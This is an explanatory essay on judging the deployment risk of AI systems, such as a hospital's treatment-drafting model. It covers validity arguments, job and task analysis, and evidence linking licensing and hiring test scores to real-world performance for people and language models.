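# Using systematic analysis of professional work to evaluate the risks of deployed AI

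## What a deployment risk evaluation has to show

A deployment risk evaluation is a test or study meant to show how often, and how badly, an AI system would fail in a stated use. Developers and buyers of AI often rely on a simpler test, called a proxy exam, and take its score as a sign of performance on a job that the exam does not contain. A medical licensing exam is one example. Industrial psychologists, human-factors researchers and licensing boards have long had methods for finding out what a job demands and building tests from the results. The best known are job analysis, cognitive task analysis and the critical incident technique, which might give evaluators of AI something better than the proxy exam.

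A hospital might want a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, to draft treatment advice. The model would read a patient's record and propose a plan, which a physician would edit or approve before anyone acted on it. As evidence, the vendor reports that the model scored well above the pass mark on a medical licensing exam. The vendor uses an exam because an answer key makes models easy to compare.

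The hospital needs an estimate of how many of every thousand drafts the model writes for its patients will contain an error that the physician misses, and how many of those errors will injure someone. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) explains that licensing exists to ensure that a practitioner has at least the minimum competence that protects the public. Passing the exam places a candidate above a cutoff but doesn't give a failure rate. Human candidates usually also have to complete a course of education and work under supervision, and the licensing board relies on all of this together, whereas the model has only an exam result.

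### Validity as an argument about a conclusion

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) defines validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people draw from scores and the actions they take on them. Validity is "not a property of the test". The same exam can therefore give good support for licensing a medical graduate but poor support for the hospital's plan, because these are different conclusions.

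Messick described two general ways that an interpretation of a test score can be wrong. The test may leave out parts of what it is supposed to measure, or the score may reflect something extraneous, as when a sight-reading exam uses a piece the musician has already practiced. A language model can have the same advantage if its training text contained the exam questions or close copies of them.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this view of validity into a procedure. The evaluator writes down every inference that leads from the test-taker's performance to the final decision, then looks for evidence for each one. Margolis and colleagues use Kane's four inferences for licensing exams, and the same inferences apply equally well to the hospital.

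| Inference | From | To | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model's answers | A score | Soundness of the answer key; agreement among human graders |
| Generalisation | The score on these questions | The score to expect on all questions of the kind | Number of questions; how well they sample the subject |
| Extrapolation | Performance on such questions | Performance in the job | Likeness of the test to the work; relation of scores to results in practice |
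| Use | Performance in the job | The decision to deploy | Good and bad consequences of deciding on this basis |

Under Kane's rule, such a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, so more evidence for a strong link does not fix a weak one. A larger exam with a better answer key would do little to help the hospital. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, advises evaluators to focus on the most questionable assumptions. Machine-learning researchers have begun to adopt the same approach. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) has the evaluator start by stating the specific inference that the benchmark scores are meant to support.

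### Where the hospital's argument breaks

Scoring is fairly easy for the hospital because a multiple-choice answer either matches the key or does not. But Messick pointed out that a total score lets good performance on some skills compensate for poor performance on others. A model that scores 92 percent might have spread its errors across many topics, or it might have made nearly all of them on drug interactions. Generalisation is also manageable if the questions are new to the model, because testing organisations know how to sample a subject and how long an exam has to be.

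The argument fails at extrapolation. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which licensing-exam questions are the evidence for a model that guides clinicians on which tests to run. Each exam question is a single prompt containing all the information needed to answer it, but clinicians gather information as they go and would go back and forth with the model. The exam also treats the model's output as the final decision, while in the hospital a physician decides whether to act on the draft. An exam score can't show whether that last difference would make the real system safer than the score suggests, or less safe, as it could be if physicians come to approve drafts without reading them closely.

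The exam leaves out much of the job. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) lists omissions that include taking a history, examining the patient, weighing other illnesses and contraindications, communicating uncertainty and deciding on incomplete information. A model that only drafts advice does not have to do all of these, but it certainly has to weigh contraindications and work from incomplete records. Margolis and colleagues also caution that knowing the right answer on a multiple-choice test does not guarantee doing the same thing in practice, which applies to people as well as models.

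The multiple-choice format also hides errors of omission almost entirely. An error of commission is harm from doing something wrong, as when the draft gives a dose too high for a patient with failing kidneys. An error of omission is harm from leaving out something the patient needed, as when the draft never asks for the blood test that would have revealed the kidney trouble. Exam candidates choose from five listed actions, but on the ward they would have to think of the right action themselves.

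The final inference, from job performance to the decision, has all these problems, and scale adds another. A licensing board that passes an incompetent doctor puts that doctor's patients at risk, while a hospital that adopts a faulty model may get the same fault in every draft that involves the model's weakness. Reynolds (2026) makes the general point in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*: developers can build one component into many applications and run it at high volume, so an unsupported inference becomes a repeated, correlated failure.

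A second study may not repair the hospital's chain of inference. Even if good research shows that senior physicians catch most of the errors in junior doctors' notes, that finding and the exam result may both be sound and still not support the claim the hospital needs. Reynolds calls this non-composition, meaning that warrant for each of two inferences does not by itself give warrant for the two in sequence. The exam tested a model on its own and the review study examined notes written by people, so neither involved a physician checking this model's drafts, whose errors may be quite different from a junior doctor's. The findings can be combined only if they match in the thing studied, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period, or if separate evidence supports the link between them.

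Reynolds also describes how a local study can replace the benchmark. The hospital runs the model on a sample of its own cases, has physicians review the drafts as they would on the ward, and counts the errors that remain. The argument then no longer depends on the exam score. This approach seems better, but the hospital still has to decide which cases to sample and what to count as an error.

### Evidence from content and evidence from prediction

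An evaluator can support the step from test to job with evidence about the test's content or with evidence that its scores predict results.

Content evidence concerns whether the test covers the work. For AI evaluations, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames this as whether the evaluation covers everything it claims to measure or only a part that is easy to measure. On Messick's account, the tasks should be relevant to the domain and represent all its important parts. Fifty real discharge prescriptions would be relevant to the hospital's use of the model, but they would be a poor sample of that use if the model will also advise on intensive-care patients.

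Predictive evidence concerns whether test scores forecast the criterion, which is the real result the test is supposed to predict, such as patient harm or job performance. An evaluator gathers this evidence by recording scores, waiting, and checking whether high scorers did better on the criterion than low scorers.

Licensing bodies justify their exams mainly by their content. Knapp and Knapp (1995), in *Practice Analysis*, report that measurement experts and American courts both treat content as the most relevant evidence for a licensing test, and that boards rarely have to produce other kinds. Predictive evidence is also hard to collect. Margolis and colleagues note that the ideal predictive study would show that people who pass perform competently and people who fail do not, but people who fail never get to practise. AI evaluators avoid part of this problem because they can run a low-scoring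 model on old patient records without exposing anyone to its advice. But old records do not show what would have happened if a patient's physician had followed the model instead of their own judgment.

Either kind of evidence can mislead on its own. A test may include the work but score only a small part of it, and a score gives no evidence about the parts of a work product that nobody checked (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026, *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*). If the hospital asks for complete treatment plans but its graders check only the name of the drug, a high score is no evidence that the doses, follow-up or anything else in the plan is right. A test may also predict performance well without including the work, but that prediction has been shown only for the group the researchers studied. Medical graduates who do well in exams have also spent years with patients, and their scores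 may partly reflect that experience. A model can reach the same score without it. Messick's requirement that a link between score and criterion make theoretical sense, as well as appear in the data, guards against applying the link to models without examining it.

### Three ways of studying work

To build a test with the right content, the hospital has to know what the work is. Messick named job analysis as one way to decide what a test should cover. He observed that a task can be important because people actually do it or because it distinguishes experts, and these criteria would usually select different tasks. Someone worried about harm is also interested in the occasions when the work went badly.

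Job analysis systematically lists the tasks people do in a job, usually with ratings of each task's frequency and importance. Licensing boards use a version that Knapp and Knapp call practice analysis, which they limit to the minimal but critical competencies that protect the public, excluding those that only help a practitioner succeed.

Cognitive task analysis studies how skilled people make decisions. In *Cognitive Task Analysis*, Brown, Power and Gore (2024) describe a family of methods, mostly interviews and sometimes observation, that identify the cues, judgments and knowledge behind complex work. For example, after a physician is seen stopping a drug, an interviewer tries to learn what the physician noticed and which alternatives they considered and rejected.

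The critical incident technique identifies where work goes wrong and where it goes notably right. Researchers ask workers or their supervisors for specific events in which someone's action was especially effective or ineffective, record the setting, the action and its consequences, and sort the events into categories. The psychologist John Flanagan published the technique in 1954, and cognitive task analysis later grew partly out of it. According to Brown and colleagues, the critical incident technique aims to describe what people did in an incident, while cognitive task analysis uses the incident to study the thinking behind their actions.

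All three methods supply content evidence, which the hospital can use to decide which cases to include and what counts as a bad draft. The hospital needs predictive evidence to show whether a model's score on those cases forecasts injuries to patients.

### Correlation and standardized mean difference

Studies of prediction and studies that compare ways of training or working mostly report one of two statistics. Both use the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average.

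A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a group. To calculate it, a researcher expresses each person's exam score and outcome as distances from the group average in standard deviations, multiplies the two distances for each person, and averages the products. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means the plotted points fall exactly on a rising line. Intermediate values are weaker than they sound. With a correlation of 0.3 between two bell-shaped sets of scores, about 60 of every 100 people in the top half on the exam would also be in the top half on the outcome, compared with 50 by chance. With a correlation of 0.5, about 67 would. If researchers can follow only those who passed, the correlation they see will usually be lower than it would be among all candidates, because the low scorers are missing.

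A standardized mean difference, often written *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If scores are bell-shaped, a difference of 0.5 means that the average member of the better group does better than about 69 percent of the other group.

Neither statistic measures how often a model fails. A correlation can be perfect while every candidate performs badly, since it depends only on how the candidates compare with one another. It also can't be calculated for a single model, so the hospital would have to use one calculated from a group of people or other models. A standardized mean difference compares averages, so a model whose drafts are better than physicians' on average could still injure more patients if its rare bad drafts are much worse than theirs.

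## How well exam scores predict safe work, for people and for AI

Licensing boards seldom have to show that their exams predict anything, but medical researchers have compared physicians' exam scores with later complaints and patient deaths. Physicians with higher scores had somewhat fewer of both. If the hospital's candidate were a newly trained doctor, the exam result would deserve some weight. Whether a language model's result deserves the same weight depends on whether the model also has the other qualities that usually accompany a high score in people.

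### Physicians' scores and their patients

*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz et al., 2007) followed 3,424 physicians in Ontario and Quebec through their first 2 to 12 years of practice. Patients filed 1,116 complaints against them, and regulators upheld 696 after investigation. The physicians had taken a written exam, usually at the end of medical school, and later a clinical skills exam in which they questioned and examined people trained to play patients.

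The written exam had about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 short cases. The cases tested only critical decisions in which a physician's mistake could affect the patient. Candidates wrote in an answer or chose from a menu, and the grading covered errors of omission as well as commission.

The table shows the change in upheld complaints associated with a drop of two standard deviations in score, roughly the drop from the 84th percentile to the 16th.

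| Part of the exams | All upheld complaints | Complaints about quality of care |
|---|---|---|
| Written: multiple choice | 25% more | 29% more (not significant) |
| Written: critical decisions | 51% more | 77% more |
| Clinical: communication | 38% more | 38% more |
| Clinical: history and examination | 2% fewer (not significant) | No change |
| Clinical: problem solving | 2% more (not significant) | 1% more (not significant) |

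The critical-decision cases had the strongest link to complaints, even though there were few of them and their scores were less consistent than the multiple-choice scores. Inconsistency usually weakens a score's link to other measures. But the margins of error for the two written parts overlap, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

Two of the three clinical parts of the exam had no relation to complaints, despite their hands-on format. Tamblyn and colleagues suspect that the choice of material explains this, since the written cases, unlike the clinical exercises, concentrated on decisions that physicians tend to get wrong. Complaints rose as scores on the written cases fell from 600 to 450, on a scale where 500 is average. They did not change systematically outside that range, so physicians with exceptionally high scores had no fewer complaints than those with good scores.

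Complaints are a fairly mild criterion. None of the 696 led to the immediate loss of a physician's licence, and only about a tenth led to recommendations for counselling, training or discipline. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (2014) uses deaths instead. It covers 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure, under the care of 2,525 physicians who had trained abroad. After adjustment for severity of illness and differences among physicians and hospitals, each standard deviation in score on a US licensing exam in clinical knowledge was associated with a 4 percent change in the risk of death.

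Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied 6,898 newly trained hospitalists (physicians who specialise in hospital patients) and 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Patients whose physician scored in the top quarter on the board certification exam were 8.0 percent less likely to die within seven days of admission than those whose physician scored in the bottom quarter (margin of error 3.1 to 13.0 percent). Since 3.5 percent of all the patients died within seven days, the difference is about three deaths per thousand admissions. Within 30 days of admission, patients of the top-quarter physicians were 3.5 percent less likely to die.

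The hospitalists' training programmes had also rated them at the end of residency, but those ratings predicted none of the outcomes. In this case, a written exam predicted patient deaths better than the physicians' trainers did.

These results do not show that exam knowledge itself prevented deaths. Gray and colleagues compared physicians within the same hospital, so high scorers' better results are not just due to better hospitals hiring them. But high scorers may differ in other ways, such as the quality of their training. Gray and some co-authors also had an interest in the result, because they work for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which develops the exam (Medical Xpress, 2024).

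The same board announced another study in ABIM (2025), covering more than 4,000 hospitalists and 260,000 hospital stays, which again found that higher scores went with fewer early deaths. But the physicians had treated those patients in the two years before they took the assessment, so the study did not test whether scores predict later outcomes. Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* attacked the study as flawed observational research by people with a stake in the result. The organisation behind the main US licensing exam has also publicised a favourable study, of nearly 200,000 hospital stays, in USMLE's *New Study* (2023).

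The interests are a reason for caution, but the results agree in direction across different exams, different outcomes and two countries. Exam scores give some information about how safely a physician will practise. The effects are small, though, and they come from comparing physicians who had nearly all qualified already.

### Knowledge tests and work samples in hiring

One alternative to a written exam is a work sample, in which the candidate does part of the job. The evidence from hiring does not show that work samples predict job performance better than written tests do.

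Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, re-examined decades of research on hiring tests using meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. They looked at the correlation between test scores and later job performance, as measured by ratings or other means. Researchers usually adjust this correlation upwards because unreliable performance ratings lower the observed correlation, and because the people hired may have a narrower range of scores than the people who applied, which lowers it further.

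Sackett and colleagues objected to how earlier reviewers had made the second adjustment. Those reviewers based its size on studies of applicants, where the narrowing can be severe, and applied it to every study. But about 80 percent of the studies tested people already in the job, whom employers had almost never hired based on that test. The narrowing is usually slight for them, so a large adjustment exaggerates the correlation. Without it, the estimate for tests of general mental ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31.

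The correlation for work samples fell from 0.54 to 0.33, mainly because the new estimate draws on more recent studies. The correlation was 0.40 for job knowledge tests and 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same planned questions. Using the previous section's measure, about 63 of every 100 people in the top half on a job knowledge test would also be in the top half on performance, against about 61 for a work sample. Results also vary between workplaces. In roughly nine out of ten settings, the correlation should exceed 0.23 for knowledge tests and a nearly identical 0.21 for work samples.

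So the simple argument that work samples predict better than written tests fails, at least for people. But the two figures come from separate sets of studies in different jobs. A fairer comparison would give both tests to the same workers, as the US armed forces did in the 1980s. The knowledge figure also comes from tests written for the specific job. Those tests had an unadjusted correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for a wider set that included irrelevant tests, such as a mechanical aptitude test for stenographers.

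Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) take this as support for studying the job first in their follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. Their top-ranked tests all draw on the content of a particular job, whether by asking what workers know, watching them work or asking what they did in a past situation. Tests of general traits ranked lower. If they are right, relevance to the job matters more than whether the test is written or practical, which fits the success of the critical-decision cases in Canada.

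These figures are also weak evidence for the hospital because the performance measures were mostly supervisors' ratings of overall performance. A supervisor may give a high rating to someone who makes one grave mistake a year, so a test that predicts these ratings may not predict injuries. In the hospitalist study, the training programmes' ratings did not predict how patients fared.

### Applying the human evidence to a model

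Every physician in these studies had been through medical school and supervised practice. A language model has its exam score without that background, so the studies can't show how it would do at work.

Even among physicians, written exam scores predict clinical skill rather poorly. In the Canadian data, the written and clinical exams correlated at 0.40, and the multiple-choice score correlated with communication at only 0.10. The second correlation is low partly because the communication score was based on three or four cases per candidate. Still, if knowledge and skill are this weakly correlated in people who learned both together, an evaluator has little reason to infer one from the other in a system that learned from text.

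Some evidence suggests that abilities group differently in AI models than in people. In *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected scores for more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks by the human ability each is supposed to measure. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated a rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two rank the models. Benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank the models in much the same order.

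Five of the six exam benchmarks, including one built from Chinese school and professional exams, ranked models similarly, with rank correlations above 0.7 with one another. But three tests of summarising text fell into three separate groups, so a model that did well on one might do badly on another. Two tests of common-sense reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.058. Zan and colleagues found no connection in their models between understanding a text and summarising it, although people who understand a text well can usually summarise it.

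This evidence is limited because the main analysis used 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which are small by current standards. Some of the low correlations may also reflect badly made benchmarks rather than separate abilities in the models. Still, evaluators have reason to check whether two skills go together in a model before relying on one as a sign of the other.

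The vendor could reply that model scores correlate too, often more strongly than people's do. The exam benchmarks are one example, and *ORQA*, a set of questions about the professional knowledge of 116 occupations, is another. Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026) compared its ranking of models with the one from GDPval, in which models carry out work tasks that experts wrote. The rank correlation was 0.90 over the five models tested on both, and 0.92 over eleven models for a version of GDPval with a different scoring method.

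If the hospital had to choose between two models and knew nothing else about them, this would be a good reason to prefer the one with the higher exam score. But it is weaker evidence than it appears. With five models and no ties, a rank correlation of 0.90 means the two rankings differ only by a swap of one pair of neighbours. Newer and larger models also tend to beat older and smaller ones at nearly everything, so any two tests given to a mixture of both will probably agree, even if they measure quite different things. A harder check would compare exam scores with a benchmark such as NOHARM, which grades medical advice by the harm it could do.

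We also can't infer the failure rate from agreement between the rankings, or from any other correlation alone. The best of the eleven models might make a dangerous error in one draft out of fifty or in one out of five thousand.

### What happened when people used the models

The hospital's plan also includes a physician, whom the exam leaves out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, examined what happens when people use LLMs for medical help, though its participants were members of the public rather than physicians. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom medical scenarios to handle as if they were at home. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema.

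Three doctors had written ten such scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person should consider. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They collected 600 responses for each group.

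The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models.

The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent of cases. People using a model did so in fewer than 44.2 percent, about the same as the control group. The models typically cleared the 60 percent pass mark on exam questions about the same conditions, yet even with no user involved, they misjudged how urgently someone needed care in more than 40 percent of cases.

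Most of the drop in naming conditions happened in two steps. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, often because users had not told them enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in 7 of those the user supplied more later. Second, users failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were right. The conditions that users finally listed were right only slightly more often, at 38.7 percent.

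The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers also tested whether exam scores would have predicted the users' poor results. They selected 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams that covered the same conditions. For each scenario, they compared each model's exam score with the success rate of the people who had used that model. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam while its users succeeded less than 20 percent of the time.

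The researchers also tried a cheaper test, in which another language model played the patient in 300 simulated conversations, but it did not predict how real people would do either. The simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than real people did, and they had trouble with different scenarios.

The participants in the experiment were acting out a scenario and were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions and put the urgent point first, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for the systems on sale in late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit. The trial with real users revealed a problem that the exam and the simulation both missed, and this finding about method is less likely to become outdated.

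The hospital's arrangement could help because its model reads a patient record instead of depending on what a frightened person chooses to type, and because a physician is better placed than a layperson to recognise a good suggestion. But professionals may also fail to use good advice. Bean and colleagues point to earlier work in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another study, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it.

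### Reactor operators and other occupations

Researchers still give professional exams to models, and some of the results are useful for drawing narrow conclusions. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, tested a model that a power company could run on a single workstation. They used 14 past papers of an exam that the US nuclear regulator gave to prospective reactor operators until 2021. The exam covered fundamentals such as reactor theory and thermodynamics, and candidates needed at least 80 percent to pass, without rounding up.

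The model as released answered 52 percent of the questions correctly and passed none of the 14 papers. Hwang and colleagues then trained it on 3,577 questions from the regulator's own question bank, with worked explanations written by a stronger model, and let it look up passages in government handbooks. After these changes, it answered 79.8 percent correctly and passed 8 papers. They do not claim that it passes the exam, and they say that no one would call a person with that record reliably qualified.

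The source of the model's improvement matters as much as its size. The regulator took most of each exam directly from that question bank. The researchers removed every question that matched an exam question word for word, but reworded versions stayed in the training set and may have raised the model's scores. On one 2015 exam the trained model scored 68 percent, more than 11 points below its average for that type of reactor, while the untrained model did only slightly worse than usual. Hwang and colleagues think the training questions covered that exam's content poorly. An operator relying on the model would have had no sign that its answers on that content were less reliable.

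The study supports a claim about knowledge of engineering fundamentals. The exam has no questions on emergency procedures or a particular plant's rules, and human candidates also had to pass a written exam for their site and an operating test. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a score above the threshold would support using such a model to assist a licensed operator. Without evidence on what the exam leaves out, that inference is incomplete in the same way as the hospital's.

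ORQA is much broader, covering all 21 major groups of occupations. Krishnan and colleagues started from the US government's classification of occupations, found documents from regulators, licensing bodies and professional associations for each occupation, and had a language model turn passages into multiple-choice questions. After checking, 480 questions remained. The best of 15 models answered 62.4 percent correctly from memory, and the leading models reached 78 to 80 percent when they could search the web.

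Those percentages do not estimate how much of an occupation's knowledge a model has, because the researchers deliberately made the set harder by removing any question that three weaker models could all answer. Many occupations also have only a few questions. GPT-5.4 got every question for actuaries and sheet metal workers wrong, but that is weak evidence of how it would do across either occupation. ORQA is useful for comparing models and identifying occupations that deserve a closer look. Krishnan and colleagues treat a right answer as agreement with an authoritative source, not as a sign that the model would make the correct decision at work.

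The choice of questions depends on what organisations have published, and the main score weights every question equally. A question about how much anaesthetic gas a veterinary team may safely breathe counts as much as one about what pay a particular airline's flight attendants are due when passengers board, get off a delayed flight and board again.

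## Job analysis: listing and weighting the tasks

If relevance to the job matters as much as the hiring research suggests, an evaluator needs a list of the tasks that physicians will give the hospital's model and a rule for how much of the test to devote to each. Job analysis provides both. The US armed forces and American licensing boards have used it on a large scale, and their records show that it can easily miss the rare and dangerous parts of a job.

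### From a job to a test blueprint

The evaluator first sets the limits of the job. Licensing boards study newly qualified practitioners, because they use the exam to decide who can enter the profession. The hospital might limit its study to treatment drafts for adults on general wards. Using the model in intensive care would then require another study.

Next the evaluator writes task statements, which usually pair a verb with an object, as in "adjust the dose of a blood thinner". The evaluator can draw on training manuals, earlier studies, interviews, observation and O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the work and worker requirements of jobs across the American economy. Some AI benchmarks sample their tasks from O*NET. But each entry covers a whole occupation nationwide, so the hospital could use it only as a starting list.

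Knapp and Knapp recommend that a consultant draft the list from documents and from interviews with five to ten practitioners, and that a committee of 12 to 15 experts then correct it. They warn against letting the committee write the list from scratch, because even a large and varied group of experts is prone to selective perception.

Workers then rate each task's frequency and importance. Their ratings depend on how the scale is worded. For example, billing may rate highly when workers are asked how important a task is to their own practice, but probably won't when they are asked how important competence in the task is for protecting the public.

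Finally, the analysts drop tasks that fall below some threshold. A group of experts then turns the rest into a test blueprint, a plan for what share of the test each task or topic gets.

### How the weighting treats a rare, grave task

Suppose the hospital's physicians will ask the model for four kinds of draft. The evaluator has counted how many of each kind occur in every 1,000 drafts, and physicians have rated the importance of each kind from 1 to 4. The numbers are invented.

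| Task | Drafts per 1,000 | Importance | Share by frequency alone | Share by frequency × importance | Share by rated frequency × importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a long-standing prescription | 700 | 2 | 70.0% | 60.7% | 29.6% |
| Adjust a dose after a blood test | 200 | 3 | 20.0% | 26.0% | 33.3% |
| Plan medicines for discharge | 95 | 3 | 9.5% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| Treat a suspected bloodstream infection | 5 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 14.8% |

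In a test of 200 cases, weighting by frequency alone gives the infection task one case. Multiplying each task's count by the task's importance, then dividing by the sum of the products, gives it about two. Importance makes little difference because it ranges only from 2 to 4 here, while the counts range from 5 to 700.

The last column uses a frequency rating in place of the count. Analysts seldom have counts, so they ask workers to rate frequency on a scale, such as from 1 (yearly) to 4 (weekly). A weekly task happens about 50 times as often as a yearly one, but its rating is only four times as high. If the four tasks have frequency ratings of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the infection task gets about 30 of the 200 cases. Using the rating scale adds far more cases for this task than multiplying by importance does.

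A test needs enough cases of a task to reveal a fault. If the model mishandles one infection in ten, a test with two infection cases would miss the problem 81 percent of the time, while a test with 30 would miss it about 4 percent of the time. An evaluator who began by dropping every task that makes up less than 1 percent of drafts would have removed the infection task before considering its importance.

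Knapp and Knapp therefore let the experts override the ratings. They say problems that are "uncommon, but harmful if missed" may deserve more weight than the survey data indicate, and they cite Kane's advice to weight importance well above frequency when the aim is to protect the public.

Giving a rare task extra cases distorts the overall failure rate, but the evaluator can correct for this by weighting each task's failure rate by the task's real share of the work. If the model fails in 10 percent of infection drafts and 1 percent of all others, its raw failure rate on the 200-case test would be about 2.4 percent. The weighted rate, which is the rate to expect on the wards, would be about 1 percent. The hospital needs the counts for this weighting, even if it ignores them when choosing cases.

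### The military's hands-on tests

The largest trial of job analysis as a basis for testing was the US military's Job Performance Measurement Project. The four services set out to measure how well people did their military jobs and to check the ASVAB, the written test that decides who may enlist, against the results. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) explains that the project began after the Department of Defense told Congress in 1980 that it had been mis-scoring the ASVAB, and some legislators came to doubt the test's value.

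The services began with every task in a job and cut the list in stages until it was short enough to test. The National Academies' *The Development of Job Performance Measures* describes how the Navy did this for radiomen. Researchers listed about 500 tasks. Two senior training staff removed those that were common to sailors in general or merely administrative, and 17 supervisors merged, split and reworded the rest until 124 remained. Radiomen rated how often they did each task and how complicated it was, while supervisors rated its importance to the mission and how often people got it wrong. The Navy chose 22 tasks for the hands-on test.

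The Marine Corps relied more on random selection. It divided the basic infantry job into 13 areas, such as land navigation and first aid, and gave each one 10 to 30 minutes of a roughly four-hour test, depending on its importance. Within each area, researchers drew subtasks at random, giving those with more distinct actions a higher chance of selection. An examiner watched each marine and marked every step as done or not done.

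The score for a subtask was the percentage of steps done correctly, so every step counted equally. Before inspecting a grenade launcher, a marine had to clear the rifle, which included setting the selector to safe and moving the charging handle forward. Forgetting either step lowered the score by the same amount. Without severity weights, the hospital's graders would make the same mistake by counting a missed allergy and a missing date as one error each.

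Danger, cost and time also limited what the tests covered. Only the Marine Corps kept any live firing. The Army's infantry test had soldiers load, clear and maintain their weapons without firing them, and the Air Force had mechanics explain some engine repairs instead of doing them, because a mistake would have been too expensive. The Marine Corps dropped digging a fighting hole, which would have taken about two-thirds of the 368 minutes it estimated for testing one area in full. These changes leave some doubt about how well the scores represent the whole job. People who evaluate an AI using old patient records have less need to make such changes.

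#### Which tasks reached the test

The National Research Council compared the 22 tasks the Navy chose for its test with the full list of 124. On average, 60 percent of radiomen had performed a given task on the test, versus 36 percent for the full list. A random draw would almost never produce so large a difference. The chosen tasks were also slightly less complicated than average and only slightly more important.

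The Navy meant to choose critical tasks, but its definition of critical included the time people spent on a task, which favoured common ones. The council adds that experts may think of frequent tasks as typical because they come to mind easily. In the full list, importance was almost uncorrelated with frequency (−0.07), so a test that favours common tasks doesn't automatically favour important ones.

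Knapp and Knapp report that other studies found the opposite, with frequency and importance ratings so closely correlated that one added little. The results may differ because of who did the rating. In the Navy, radiomen rated frequency and supervisors rated importance, whereas a person who rates both may give high marks to whatever is familiar. If so, the hospital would do better to take frequency from its records and ask physicians only about importance.

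The council preferred to sort tasks into groups and draw at random within each group, which lets an evaluator generalise to the whole job with a known margin of error. Most of the services resisted, partly because a random draw could produce a test that officials would not recognise as reflecting the job. As a compromise, the council suggested generating many random samples by computer, discarding the unrepresentative ones, letting experts reject up to about a tenth of the remainder, and picking one at random from the rest.

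#### What predicted hands-on performance

The table gives the range of correlations between hands-on scores and other measures of the same people, as the National Research Council reports them.

| Measure | Jobs | Correlation with hands-on score |
|---|---|---|
| Written test of job knowledge | 16 | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Written test of what the training school taught | 9 (Army) | 0.14 to 0.58 |
| Ratings of job performance | 9 (Army) | 0.18 to 0.28 |
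| General entrance score | 23 | 0.10 to 0.49 (median 0.26) |
| General entrance score, adjusted because low scorers could not enlist | 23 | 0.13 to 0.67 (median 0.38) |

Scores on the job knowledge tests correlated fairly well with scores on the hands-on tests. The correlation for Army medical specialists was 0.46. At that level, about 65 of every 100 people in the top half on the written test would also be in the top half on the hands-on test. For one group of Navy machinists, correcting for unreliable scoring raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.55. Even so, the council concluded that the two kinds of test do not measure exactly the same thing.

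The school tests most closely resemble a licensing exam, since they covered only what the classes had taught. In seven of the nine Army jobs, they predicted hands-on performance less well than the job knowledge tests did. For tank crews, the correlation with hands-on performance was 0.23 for the school test and 0.47 for the job knowledge test. This is some of the best evidence that studying the job improves a written test, although the job knowledge tests may have had an advantage if they covered some of the same tasks as the hands-on tests.

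Ratings did worse than job knowledge tests in all nine Army jobs. This is another reason to be cautious about the hiring research, which relied mostly on such ratings.

The entrance scores correlated positively with hands-on performance in every job, but only weakly in some. For air traffic controllers, the correlation was 0.16 even after adjustment. In all 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs with the necessary data, a combination of subtests that the service had matched to the job predicted performance slightly better than the general score did (a median adjusted correlation of 0.50 against 0.46). The military still uses the ASVAB, and according to DTAC's *Appropriate Uses of ASVAB Scores* (2026), it is a good predictor of job knowledge and job performance.

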